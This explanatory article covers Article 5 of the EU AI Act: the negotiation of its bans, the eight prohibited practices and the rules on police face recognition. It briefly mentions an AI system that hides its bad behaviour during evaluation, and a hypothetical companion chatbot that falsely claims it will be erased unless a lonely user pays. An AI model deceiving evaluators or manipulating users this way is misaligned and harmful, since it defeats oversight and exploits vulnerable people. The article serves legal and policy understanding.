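# Article 5 of the EU AI Act: prohibited practices as legally binding AI red lines

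## How the list of banned practices was negotiated, 2018 to 2024

Article 5 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act bans certain uses of AI in the EU, including social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases and, with exceptions, live face recognition by police in public places. Eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. An amendment of July 2026 added two more, on AI-generated intimate material made without consent and on child sexual abuse material, taking effect on 2 December 2026.

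The Act is an EU regulation, so it binds people, companies and authorities in all 27 member states directly, without first being written into national law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes such laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, must both accept the same text for it to pass. Each works out its own position, and negotiators then look for a compromise in closed meetings called trilogues.

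The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview draws as a pyramid. The great majority of systems are at the bottom and face few or no new duties. The next level covers systems such as chatbots, whose makers must tell people that they are dealing with a machine. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or marks exams, are legal if they meet requirements on testing, documentation and human oversight. The top level contains the practices prohibited by Article 5, which are illegal whatever the safeguards, unless the text grants an exception. The Commission counts nine of these where others count ten, because it treats the two newest bans as one. General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, fall outside the pyramid and have their own chapter in the Act.

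The Act places duties mainly on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. For example, a firm that sells emotion-recognition software is a provider, and a call centre that uses it on its staff is a deployer. Most of the bans apply to both, but the ban on live face recognition covers only use.

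### What makes a ban a red line

In diplomacy, a red line is a limit that a government announces in advance, threatening to respond if another government crosses it. Barack Obama set a famous one in August 2012 over the use of chemical weapons in Syria. A year later, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States did not strike. Instead, it agreed with Russia on the removal of Syria's declared stockpile. People still argue over whether that was a failure, but the episode left behind the idea that a red line is roughly as effective as the response that backs it.

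Campaigners have since applied the term to AI. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which two civil society groups run, defines red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours of AI "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Its organisers launched it at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. In their press release, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), they asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered the AI Act through Parliament. The organisers want any treaty to include a clear list of prohibitions, verification methods that outsiders can audit, and an independent oversight body. They cite the top tier of the EU's Act as an existing red line.

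Taken together, the diplomatic usage and the Call imply that a ban must pass four tests. Its threshold must be clear enough for a company or police force to tell beforehand whether a plan would cross it. Its exceptions must be narrow. (Read strictly, "under any circumstances" would allow none, a standard few laws could meet.) Someone must be able to detect a breach, and the response must be credible enough that a potential offender expects it. The threshold and exceptions depend largely on wording, which Europe's institutions fought over from 2018 to 2024.

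### The expert group of 2018–2019

The phrase "red lines" entered EU policy through the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a 52-member committee that the Commission set up in June 2018 and asked first for ethics guidelines. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for drafting the red lines. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, that the two held workshops and drew up a list of things Europe should never do with AI. The list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic facial identification, and AI systems that hide the fact that they are AI.

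The list began as prohibitions but was published as concerns. An early draft leaked with a section of "Red Lines", applications that "should not happen on EU-territory", according to the law firm Freshfields' note *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*. When the expert group (AI HLEG) published its draft on 18 December 2018, the heading had become "Critical concerns raised by AI", and the experts acknowledged beneath it that they had not agreed on how far the items were concerns. The substance had changed too. On the scoring of citizens, for instance, they now warned against large-scale scoring by public authorities, "especially" where it was disproportionate or breached fundamental rights, and for narrower schemes they asked for transparency and, ideally, an opt-out. Developers can weigh such concerns against other considerations, which a red line is meant to prevent.

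Metzinger (2019) told an audience at the European Parliament on 19 March 2019 that "There are no non-negotiable Red Lines any more", three weeks before the final guidelines appeared. He blamed industry. By Klöver and Fanta's count, 26 of the group's 52 members came from companies or their lobbies and only four were experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, also a member, said the head of the trade association Digitaleurope had got the term removed. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment, so industry's account is missing. Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group did not use, shared his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

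Other facts fit this account less well. The group adopted the guidelines by consensus, and no member, including Metzinger, attached a dissent, though any of them could have. A passage on the long-term risks of very advanced AI was also removed, and Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, had objected to it and threatened to leave. The final text still stated that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that developers should not proceed where no acceptable trade-off exists. Another member, Hasselbalch, judged the negotiation a success on the whole in *A human centric approach to AI*, but she agreed with Metzinger that guidelines were not enough for citizen scoring and autonomous weapons, which needed regulation.

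In a newspaper article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger himself called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject and put his hope for real red lines in the next Commission. The expert group had been unable to agree on prohibitions in that voluntary code, but within three months it recommended that legislators ban mass scoring of citizens. The recommendation appeared in its second paper, AI HLEG's *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published on 26 June. Access Now's *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* criticized the paper for putting the uptake of AI first, but applauded the proposed ban and the call for criteria for drawing red lines.

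### From open letters to a proposal

A leaked draft of the Commission's White Paper on AI floated a ban of three to five years on face recognition in public places, but the version it published in February 2020 asked for a public debate instead. On 12 January 2021, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, and 61 others, by EDRi's count, wrote to the Commission calling for red lines on AI (*Civil society calls for AI red lines*, 2021).

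EDRi's letter, *Civil society call for the introduction of red lines* (2021), asked for bans on some uses of AI and weaker restrictions on others. The signatories wanted outright bans on biometric mass surveillance and on predictive policing, meaning software that forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them. At borders, they wanted a ban or a moratorium until independent assessors had checked the systems against human rights law. For welfare and for risk scores in criminal courts, they asked only for legal limits. Their examples included SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, and a Polish tool for profiling the unemployed. They said existing law was not enough because data protection rules prohibited most processing of biometric data but allowed exceptions wide enough for police and companies to work around the rules. eucrim's *Plans to Regulate AI Technology Enabling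 Biometric Mass Surveillance under Fire* reported that on 8 March, 116 members of Parliament backed the calls for bans.

A draft of the law that leaked in April 2021 would have let public authorities carry out the banned practices to protect public security. In another open letter, EDRi (2021) objected that the draft's exceptions were broad enough to undermine "the very principle of a prohibition". The Commission dropped that general exception from the proposal it published on 21 April, and attached exceptions to only one ban.

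The European Commission's 2021 proposal contained four bans. Two covered manipulative AI that was likely to cause physical or psychological harm, either by using subliminal techniques to distort a person's behaviour or by exploiting a group's weaknesses due to age or disability. The third covered social scoring by public authorities. The fourth barred police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places. This technology identifies people at a distance and without significant delay by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. Police could still use it to search for victims of crime such as missing children, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes.

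Two months later the EU's data protection bodies gave their view in *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. They warned that the conditions in Article 5 narrowed the bans so much that it "could turn out to be meaningless in practice". They objected to the threshold as much as the exceptions. They asked why social scoring should be wrong for a town hall but permissible for a social media company, and what counts as a "significant delay" when a system can identify thousands of people within a few hours of a demonstration.

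They asked for a ban on automated recognition of faces, gait, voices and other human features in public places, by anyone and for any purpose. They also wanted to ban using biometric data to sort people by ethnicity, gender, or political or sexual orientation; predicting whether individuals will offend; and recognising emotions outside health and research. The Commission had classed police software for predicting crime as high-risk, which would make it lawful with safeguards.

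### The dispute over live face recognition

The governments began their case with particular emergencies. If a child has been abducted, or a known terrorist suspect is moving through a railway station, a live match may find the person in minutes, where officers with photographs would take hours. States have a duty under human rights law to protect life, and a ban without exceptions would deny them a working tool when they most needed it. The EU treaties also leave national security to the member states. Under the proposal, police would need approval from a court or an independent authority before each use, except in urgent cases, and each use would be limited in time and place. Any country that wanted no live recognition could decline to pass the national law that the exceptions required.

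The rights groups and the data protection bodies answered that searching for one person requires scanning everybody. The EDPB and EDPS gave the example of airports and stations, where cameras scan an indiscriminate number of passengers so that police can identify a few. There was no good way to inform those people or let them exercise their rights. People who expect to be identified may stay away from a protest, even if the police never run a search. "Deploying remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces means the end of anonymity", the heads of the two bodies said in a statement that Computer Weekly reported.

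Much of this depends on whether the EDPB and EDPS were right to expect that the number of suspects would almost always be "high enough" to justify continuous use, whatever the conditions on paper. If so, exceptions for rare emergencies would lead to permanent systems. The governments responded with prior authorisation, which works if judges refuse requests and police obey. Even then, part of the objection remains, because a lawful search still scans every passer-by.

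### The positions of Council and Parliament

The Council settled its position, called a general approach, on 6 December 2022. It widened some of the Commission's bans but loosened the limits on police use of biometric identification. Ministers extended the ban on social scoring to private companies, as the data protection bodies had asked, and protected people whose social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. For police use, they added threats to health and to critical infrastructure to the exceptions, no longer required a threat to be imminent, and let each state include further crimes that carried a maximum sentence of at least five years. They also excluded national security and defence from the Act. Governments were divided over biometric identification. The German coalition that took office in December 2021 had promised in its programme to seek a European ban on biometric recognition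 in public spaces.

In October 2021 Parliament adopted a resolution against the automated recognition of people in public spaces, by 377 votes to 248 with 62 abstentions. Its position on the Act, adopted on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, would ban anyone from using live biometric identification in public places. Members rejected an attempt by the centre-right European People's Party to restore exceptions. Identification from recorded footage would need a court's approval and a link to a serious crime. Members also added bans on scraping faces for databases, crime prediction, biometric categorisation (sorting people by sensitive traits), and emotion recognition in policing, at borders, in workplaces and in schools. Much of the list matches what the EDPB and EDPS had requested two years earlier.

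The table compares the Commission's proposal, the Council's general approach, Parliament's amendments and the Regulation as adopted.

| Practice | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Subliminal techniques | Adds effects that nobody intended | Adds deceptive and manipulative techniques | Keeps both additions; harm must be significant |
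| Exploiting vulnerability | Age, disability | Adds social or economic situation | Adds personality traits as well | Council's version |
| Social scoring | Public authorities only | Adds private companies | Adds private companies | Public and private |
| Live biometric identification in public | Banned for police, with exceptions | Wider exceptions | Banned for all, no exceptions | Banned for police, with narrower exceptions than the Council's |
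| Identification from recordings | High-risk | High-risk | Banned without court approval | High-risk, with extra conditions |
| Predicting individual crime | High-risk | High-risk | Banned | Banned only if based solely on profiling or personality |
| Scraping faces for databases | No ban | No ban | Banned | Banned |
| Emotion recognition | No ban | No ban | Banned in policing, borders, work, education | Banned in work and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
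| Biometric categorisation | No ban | No ban | Banned for sensitive or protected traits | Banned for a shorter list of traits, with room for police |

### The bargain of December 2023

The last round of negotiations began on 6 December 2023, and the negotiators announced a deal on the 9th. Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, represented the governments, while Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache led for Parliament. Live face recognition was among the last open points. In the core exchange of the settlement, Parliament gave up its full ban and accepted that police could use the technology in listed situations. In return, the governments accepted bans that neither they nor the Commission had proposed, on scraping, emotion recognition at work and in education, biometric categorisation and some crime prediction.

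Both sides had reason to settle. With European elections due in June 2024, a failure could have left the law to a new Parliament with a different majority, and there would have been no bans in the meantime. Some concessions also mattered less than others to those who made them. An interior ministry, for example, loses nothing from a ban on reading employees' emotions. Negotiators generally narrowed Parliament's bans when they affected police work. They dropped the ban on emotion recognition by police and border guards, and added a passage protecting law enforcement to the ban on biometric categorisation. They also limited the ban on crime prediction to assessments based "solely" on profiling or personality traits, which leaves a good deal of room for systems that add some other fact. The scraping ban is the main exception, since it has no carve-out for police.

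Parliament also secured some limits on live recognition, including a closed list of crimes that was shorter than the Commission's, an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before use, and registration in an EU database. But the governments kept their principle that police may use live recognition under conditions, even though this practice had driven the campaign for red lines since 2021. Parliament had more success in lengthening the list of bans, which grew from four to eight.

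The formal steps took another half a year. The ambassadors of the 27 governments endorsed the text unanimously on 2 February 2024. Parliament approved it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council gave its final approval on 21 May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its rules were to apply after two years or more, but companies and authorities had only six months to stop the practices Article 5 bans.

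## What has been banned since February 2025

The six months ended on 2 February 2025, and two days later the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which run to more than 130 pages and give examples for every ban. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The Commission first approved them as a draft and postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready, according to its cover note, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025). Adoption took until 29 July, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, so companies had only a draft to work from for the first half-year.

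Seven of the eight original bans, points (a) to (g) of Article 5(1), apply to marketing a system as well as using it, and to companies as well as public bodies. The 2026 amendment did not change their wording, as the consolidated text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Each ban lists conditions and covers only practices that meet all of them. The Commission says authorities should read the bans narrowly, partly because breaches carry the Act's highest fines.

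The bans differ most in what an authority has to prove. For manipulation and for exploiting vulnerable people, it must show that the practice caused significant harm or is reasonably likely to. For social scoring, it must show unfair treatment. For crime prediction, face scraping, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, proving the practice itself is enough.

### Manipulation and deception

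Point (a) bans AI systems that use certain techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An authority has to show that the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and that the distorted behaviour leads to the harm.

The technique may be subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive, but the Act doesn't define these terms. The Commission takes subliminal techniques to be those that work outside a person's awareness, such as images flashed too quickly to notice. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or weaknesses in a way that undermines free choice, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information. The ban can cover manipulation that nobody planned, despite the word "purposefully". A model may learn to manipulate from its training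 data, or because manipulative outputs received better ratings in training. One of the Commission's examples of deception is a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated and suspends its bad behaviour until the evaluation ends. A chatbot that merely gets facts wrong will usually fall outside the ban if its maker has warned users, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health.

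Behaviour is materially distorted when people do something they would not otherwise have done. The Commission borrows this test from EU consumer law, under which an authority need only show that a practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision. If the system tailors its messages to one person, the authority can look at the effect on that person instead. The impairment must be "appreciable", meaning the person has a substantially weaker grasp of the options and risks, or of what the system is doing to them. Open persuasion that gives accurate information remains lawful.

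The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether it is significant depends on how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts. The harm need not have happened yet, but it matters a lot whether the company could have foreseen it and took reasonable steps to prevent it.

In a hypothetical case, a 45-year-old man who lives alone talks every night to an AI companion on his phone. The companion's maker has trained it to maximise revenue, and it has learned to plead with him late in the evening, saying it will be erased unless he buys credits. In four months he spends €8,000, most of his savings.

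- **Technique.** The threat of erasure is false, which makes it deceptive, and pleading at the hours when he is loneliest is manipulative as well. It does not help the company that no employee wrote the messages. If the character had only offered an upgrade at a clear price, this would be ordinary selling and the case would end here.
- **Material distortion.** The company's records might show that users who receive these messages spend ten times as much as those who do not. If the man had been spending just as much before the messages began, the link would be missing.
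- **Informed decision.** He paid because he believed that payment would keep the character in existence. A clear notice that this was untrue would help the company, though it might not save it. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, extends the ban to people who notice the influence but cannot resist it.
- **Significant harm.** Losing most of one's savings would very likely qualify. Had the same lie cost him €15 and done him no other harm, the ban would probably not apply. A low monthly spending limit could likewise take the app outside the ban by making a serious loss unlikely.

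The amount he lost can therefore decide the case even where the company's conduct is the same. The degree of harm also matters in the Commission's own examples. The Commission would ban a wellness chatbot that talks users into exercising without rest or water until some have heart attacks, even if the provider did not intend this. It lists an app that makes users emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour as an example of psychological harm, but considers a humanlike, engaging companion app lawful if it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. A provider may struggle to tell before launch which kind of app it is selling, since dependency develops over months and only in some users.

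### Exploiting vulnerability

The man's loneliness would not bring him under point (b), which bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation such as extreme poverty. The Commission leaves out loneliness because anybody may experience it. If he were 15, or deep in debt, point (b) could apply. An authority would then have to show that the system exploited that vulnerability, materially distorted his behaviour, and caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. It would not need to identify a special technique or prove that his decision was uninformed, because the ban is based on the assumption that people in these groups are less able to protect themselves.

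An AI toy that rewards children for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects would be illegal. A bank's lending software may lawfully consider a customer's age or financial situation if the bank follows financial and discrimination law and designs the software to protect vulnerable customers. The ban is harder to apply when software uses proxies for these traits. It covers advertising predatory loans to people in financial trouble in poor postcodes, but not targeting people by phone model and city size, although the Commission concedes that such details may also reflect how well off someone is.

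### The objection to proving harm

Legal scholars criticized the harm requirement as soon as it appeared. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that manipulative systems would stay legal unless they were likely to harm an individual physically or psychologically. They argued that, in practice, harm often builds up without any single event serious enough to meet the requirement.

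The final text addresses part of this. It covers deception and unintended effects, as well as harm to groups and financial harm, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out. A recital now also states that harm may accumulate over time. But lawmakers also raised the threshold from harm to "significant harm", and the think tank still considers it high, with some highly subjective elements.

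Later work mostly returns to that threshold. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) accepts that the ban covers a chatbot that manipulates someone into serious harm over time, but expects the harm to be difficult to prove. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that language models can mislead without making false statements, and that such output is highly likely to escape the ban. The paper is right that the bar for harm is high, but it overstates its case by treating the ban as limited to intentional, subliminal manipulation. Article 5 also covers deceptive techniques and unintended effects, and the Commission points out that under consumer law even accurate information can mislead through its presentation.

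*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that Article 5 mainly considers the harmful outcomes of manipulation, when the process is itself a harm because it bypasses a person's own reasoning. On this view, the man who lost €15 was wronged in the same way as the man who lost €8,000. The researchers therefore chose to test models for effects below the Act's threshold.

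The threshold has a reasonable defence. Without it, a ban with very large fines could cover much everyday advertising, and lesser manipulation is often illegal anyway. EU consumer law forbids misleading and aggressive selling without requiring significant harm, so the €15 lie would probably break that law. But the threshold also makes it harder for a company to predict whether the ban applies, because it can examine its techniques before launch but can only estimate how much harm they will do.

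### Social scoring

Point (c) applies when an AI system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the resulting score leads to certain kinds of worse treatment. It does not require proof of damage, and the treatment can be as mild as selection for an extra inspection. The score need not be the only cause of the treatment, as long as it plays a sufficiently important part in the decision.

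Worse treatment counts in either of two situations. The first is when it occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. The Commission gives the example of a welfare agency that predicts fraud from the nationality of a claimant's spouse or from behaviour on social media. The second is when the treatment is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. A municipality would break this rule if it withdrew benefits from residents whom its software had marked as untrustworthy for returning library books late and putting rubbish out on the wrong day. So would a library whose scoring system barred a reader for life over one late book, even though the data came from a related context.

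Ordinary credit scoring can meet some of the conditions in point (c), but it is usually allowed. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held in December 2023 that calculating a person's likelihood of repaying a loan is profiling, and the Commission says that such profiling may count as evaluation under point (c). Refusing someone a loan is also unfavourable treatment. But the ban usually doesn't apply, because the lender uses financial information to judge whether the person will repay, and the refusal is proportionate to the risk. EU consumer credit law supports this by limiting lenders to relevant economic data, such as income and expenses, and forbidding them to take information from social networks. A credit agency that decided on a home loan from unrelated personal characteristics would breach the ban. If an authority investigates, the provider and deployer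 have to show that their data and the resulting treatment are justified.

On this reading, the ban covers some systems for which campaigners had asked only for legal limits. As one example of a banned practice, the Commission describes a labour agency that scores unemployed people partly on marital status and chronic illness, and compares this to the Polish profiling tool that EDRi named in its 2021 letter.

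However, "unrelated" is vague. The Commission says that the ban may apply to a system that watches migrants in refugee camps and predicts who will try to abscond. It also says that authorities may use data on behaviour in the camps to decide on resettlement or jobs if they follow migration law, because the data is relevant to those decisions. A camp administrator might struggle to infer the second answer from the first.

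### Predicting an individual's crimes

From point (d) onwards, an authority no longer has to show how the AI system affected anyone. Point (d) covers AI systems that assess the risk that a particular person will commit a criminal offence, based solely on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. In the Commission's view, point (d) would ban a police system that predicted terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.

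The word "solely" leaves a lot of policing software lawful. Article 5 exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. For example, if detectives suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because the pair discussed buying guns in a dark web chat group, they may use an AI system to combine data on crime locations with the suspects' number plates. Other facts can also take a system outside the ban, but the Commission says these must be "real, substantial and meaningful", so that police cannot avoid the ban by adding a token fact to a profile.

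Forecasts about places are lawful because they do not assess an individual. Police can use a map of likely burglaries to decide where to patrol, but if software then counts a high-crime address against a resident, it is profiling that person and the ban may apply. The ban also does not cover predictions about companies or administrative offences, or the checks businesses run to protect their own interests.

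In one of the Commission's examples of lawful use, a judge deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial consults a risk tool that uses age group, income, employment status and social behaviour along with criminal history from similar cases. Several of these inputs resemble those in the banned terrorism system, but here the defendant already faces a charge and the judge has grounds for detention to assess. The ban does more to protect people whom nobody has reason to suspect than to stop the use of personal traits in criminal justice.

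### Scraping faces

Point (e) bans AI systems that create or expand a facial recognition database through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. Scraping is untargeted when it collects faces without looking for particular people, and scraping one group at a time still counts as untargeted if the end result is the same. The model for the ban is Clearview AI, an American company that built a face search engine for police from billions of photographs on the web. Without naming Clearview, the Commission describes a company that scrapes faces from Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Venmo, converts them into mathematical representations, and lets customers upload a photograph to look for a match.

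This is probably the clearest of the seven bans. Its effect on Clearview's business model is smaller than it looks, because that kind of scraping was already illegal under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands had fined the company before the ban took effect. The ban also doesn't cover old databases if nobody adds to them by scraping, so a company that stopped scraping would answer only to data protection law for the data it already held.

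Searching the web for matches to one uploaded photograph is lawful under point (e), since the search has a target. Collecting faces to train an image generator that produces fictitious people is also lawful under that point. The status of collections with more than one possible use is in some doubt, because the Commission says in one place that a database counts if it can be used for face recognition, and in another that databases not used for recognising people are exempt.

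### Reading emotions and sorting people by their bodies

Point (f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre may not use voice analysis to track whether its staff are angry, but it may use the same software on its customers. The ban also protects people applying for a job or for a place at a school or university.

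The Commission reads the exceptions strictly. The medical exception covers only certified medical devices and does not allow an employer to scan staff for burnout or general stress. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, not preventing theft. Detecting a driver's fatigue is lawful without an exception because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion. If a general-purpose system can recognise emotions, the Commission expects its provider to forbid the banned uses in its terms and to act on any misuse it learns of.

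Point (f) refers to inferring emotions without specifying the data used, but the Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythm, to match the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. An employer would therefore break the law by analysing its employees' typing rhythm to find out who was unhappy, but Article 5 would not stop it from having a language model read what they typed for the same purpose. This may be the largest gap in the ban, because language models have made that kind of analysis cheap.

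Point (g) bans biometric categorisation systems that sort individual people by their biometric data to infer their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. For example, a social media company may not infer users' politics from their photographs in order to send them political messages. The ban applies even if the inferences are inaccurate, since it also covers systems that are only claimed to be able to make them. It does not cover the labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or some categorisation by police. Developers may therefore label faces by ethnic group to check that their training data leaves no group out, and investigators may sort abuse images by hair colour or scars to identify victims.

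The list does not include age or gender, so the ban does not cover an advertising screen that changes its display to suit the apparent age or sex of a passer-by. The Commission also excludes sorting by clothes and accessories, because these are not biometric data. Point (g) therefore does not prohibit a camera system from picking out a woman by her headscarf, although software that infers her religion from her face is illegal anywhere in the EU.

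## Police face recognition and the other exceptions

Governments and campaigners fought longest over point (h), the last of the eight original bans. It forbids police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places unless strictly necessary for one of three purposes. Because the ban covers only use, companies may still develop and sell the technology as a high-risk system.

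### What counts as live identification

An identification is "real-time" if the system captures a face, compares it and finds a match without significant delay. The definition includes short delays, and a recital reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm, adds that "minor delays" must not be used to avoid the rules. Neither sets a limit in minutes. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a delay is significant at least once the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. On that reading, a ten-minute delay is significant at a street crossing but not in a football stadium during a match, because the spectators are probably still there.

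A system is "remote" if it identifies people without their active involvement, usually at a distance. Point (h) does not apply to automatic passport gates, because the traveller takes part by presenting a passport and the gate only checks one face against one document. It also does not apply to software that counts a crowd without identifying anyone.

A "publicly accessible space" is any physical place that an undetermined number of people can enter, whoever owns it and even if they need a ticket. Streets, shops, stadiums and stations qualify, but staff-only offices, prisons, border control areas and websites do not. Some cases are less clear, and 17 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission how to treat areas such as those around schools (Hojsík, Ódor and colleagues, 2024).

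"Law enforcement" covers the police, other bodies with police powers, and anyone acting on their behalf. The ban therefore does not apply to a supermarket that scans customers for known shoplifters in its own interest, though the supermarket must still comply with the GDPR. If it runs the same scan for the police, the ban applies.

### The three permitted purposes

Police may use live identification to search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people. They may search for a missing person even if nobody suspects a crime.

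Police may also use it to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack. The wording is looser for terrorism, where a "genuine and foreseeable" threat is enough. But Article 5(2) allows police to use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted individual, so they would need to know whom they were looking for. A general fear of an attack would not be enough, so a government could not justify months of scanning just by keeping its terrorism alert high.

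The third purpose is finding or identifying a person suspected of one of the 16 types of crime in Annex II, which include terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping, armed robbery, drug trafficking and environmental crime. The offence must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. According to Recital 33, this threshold helps to ensure that the offence is serious enough. The scope of the exception therefore depends partly on national criminal law, so an environmental offence might justify live identification in one country but not in another.

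### A search at a railway station

Police may use live identification in public for these purposes only if their member state has first passed a law that allows it. A state may choose to allow it for only some of the purposes or crimes, and may also adopt stricter rules than the Act's.

Suppose a man takes an eight-year-old girl from a playground, and a witness sees them board a tram to the main station. The police have photographs of both. Their country's law lets them use live face recognition to search for abducted children and for people suspected of kidnapping, which is punishable there by ten years in prison. The police have already assessed the system's effects on fundamental rights and registered it in the non-public section of an EU database.

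They now ask a judge, or an independent authority with binding powers, to approve this search. The request must contain objective evidence or clear indications that the search is necessary and proportionate. The judge must weigh the danger to the girl against the consequences for everyone the cameras will scan, and limit the time, the area and the people sought. A judge would probably approve a three-hour search for two faces at one station, but probably not a week-long search at every station in the country.

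In an emergency, the police can start using face recognition at once and request approval as soon as possible, at the latest within 24 hours. They can also register the system afterwards. The Act has no similar exception for the fundamental rights impact assessment, so a force that has never carried one out cannot lawfully begin.

Suppose 30,000 people pass the cameras and the software wrongly flags one in 10,000. It will produce about three false alarms and at most two correct matches, the man and the girl. Officers therefore need to check each alert. The Act also forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output, so officers could not lawfully arrest someone just because the software had matched their face.

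If the judge refuses approval afterwards, the police must stop immediately and delete the data, including any matches. According to a recital reproduced by DATUREX, they need not delete material they obtained lawfully under other legislation. The station's ordinary security recordings may therefore be kept, and police may be able to search them later under different rules.

The police must report each use to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and to the data protection authority. Those bodies send the Commission yearly reports, which include the number of requests judges decided and the outcomes, and the Commission publishes combined figures. The police notifications, yearly reports and published figures all exclude sensitive operational details. States must also notify the Commission of their national laws within 30 days of adopting them, but Article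 5 does not require the Commission to publish a list, so the public has no guaranteed central record of which states have opted in.

### Searching recordings

If the police had waited until the next day and run the station's recordings through the same software, point (h) would not have applied. The Act treats identification after the event as high-risk. *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024), a legal commentary on Verfassungsblog, is subtitled "Much ado about nothing?"

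Article 26(10) sets the rules for face recognition on recordings. Police who search for a suspect or a convicted person must ask a court or an administrative authority for approval, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They need no approval to make a first identification of a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the offence, such as footage of a burglar at a window. They may not search recordings in an untargeted way, with no link to a crime, the threat of a crime or a missing person. But the article does not list serious offences or set a sentence threshold, so even a minor theft can justify a search.

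The usual reason for treating searches of recordings more lightly is that they resemble ordinary detective work, which begins with an incident and looks for the people involved. Live scanning also lets police intervene while someone is walking to a meeting or a protest, which gives them more power over what people do. But this difference matters less to someone deciding whether to attend, because a demonstrator who expects a fine in the post has much the same reason to stay at home as one who expects to be stopped by an officer on the way. Recordings can also show police where a person went over several weeks, which a live search of one station cannot.

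### Exclusions from the whole Act

The Act excludes some activities entirely, so none of Article 5 applies to them. The broadest exclusion covers AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private contractor runs them. An intelligence service could therefore scan faces in a public square without the approval that police need to search for a kidnapped child, although national law and human rights law would still constrain it.

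Police cannot rely on the exclusion if they also use such a system against ordinary crime, because the exclusion contains the word "exclusively". The Court of Justice held in 2020, in cases on communications data, that governments also cannot put a measure beyond EU law merely by invoking national security. That limit is hard to enforce because outsiders seldom learn what a security service's systems do.

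The Act also exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing done before a product reaches the market. A company may build an emotion reader for classrooms and test it in its own laboratory, but the exemption for product testing ends when the company takes the system into a working school. Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act* reports that supervised trials of biometric identification in real conditions need neither a rights assessment nor registration, and that the legal scholar Douwe Korff warned that police might use a system under trial in an emergency.

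The remaining exclusions are smaller. Deployers' duties do not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and the Act exempts some foreign authorities that cooperate with European police under agreements with adequate safeguards. Free and open-source systems get no exemption from Article 5.

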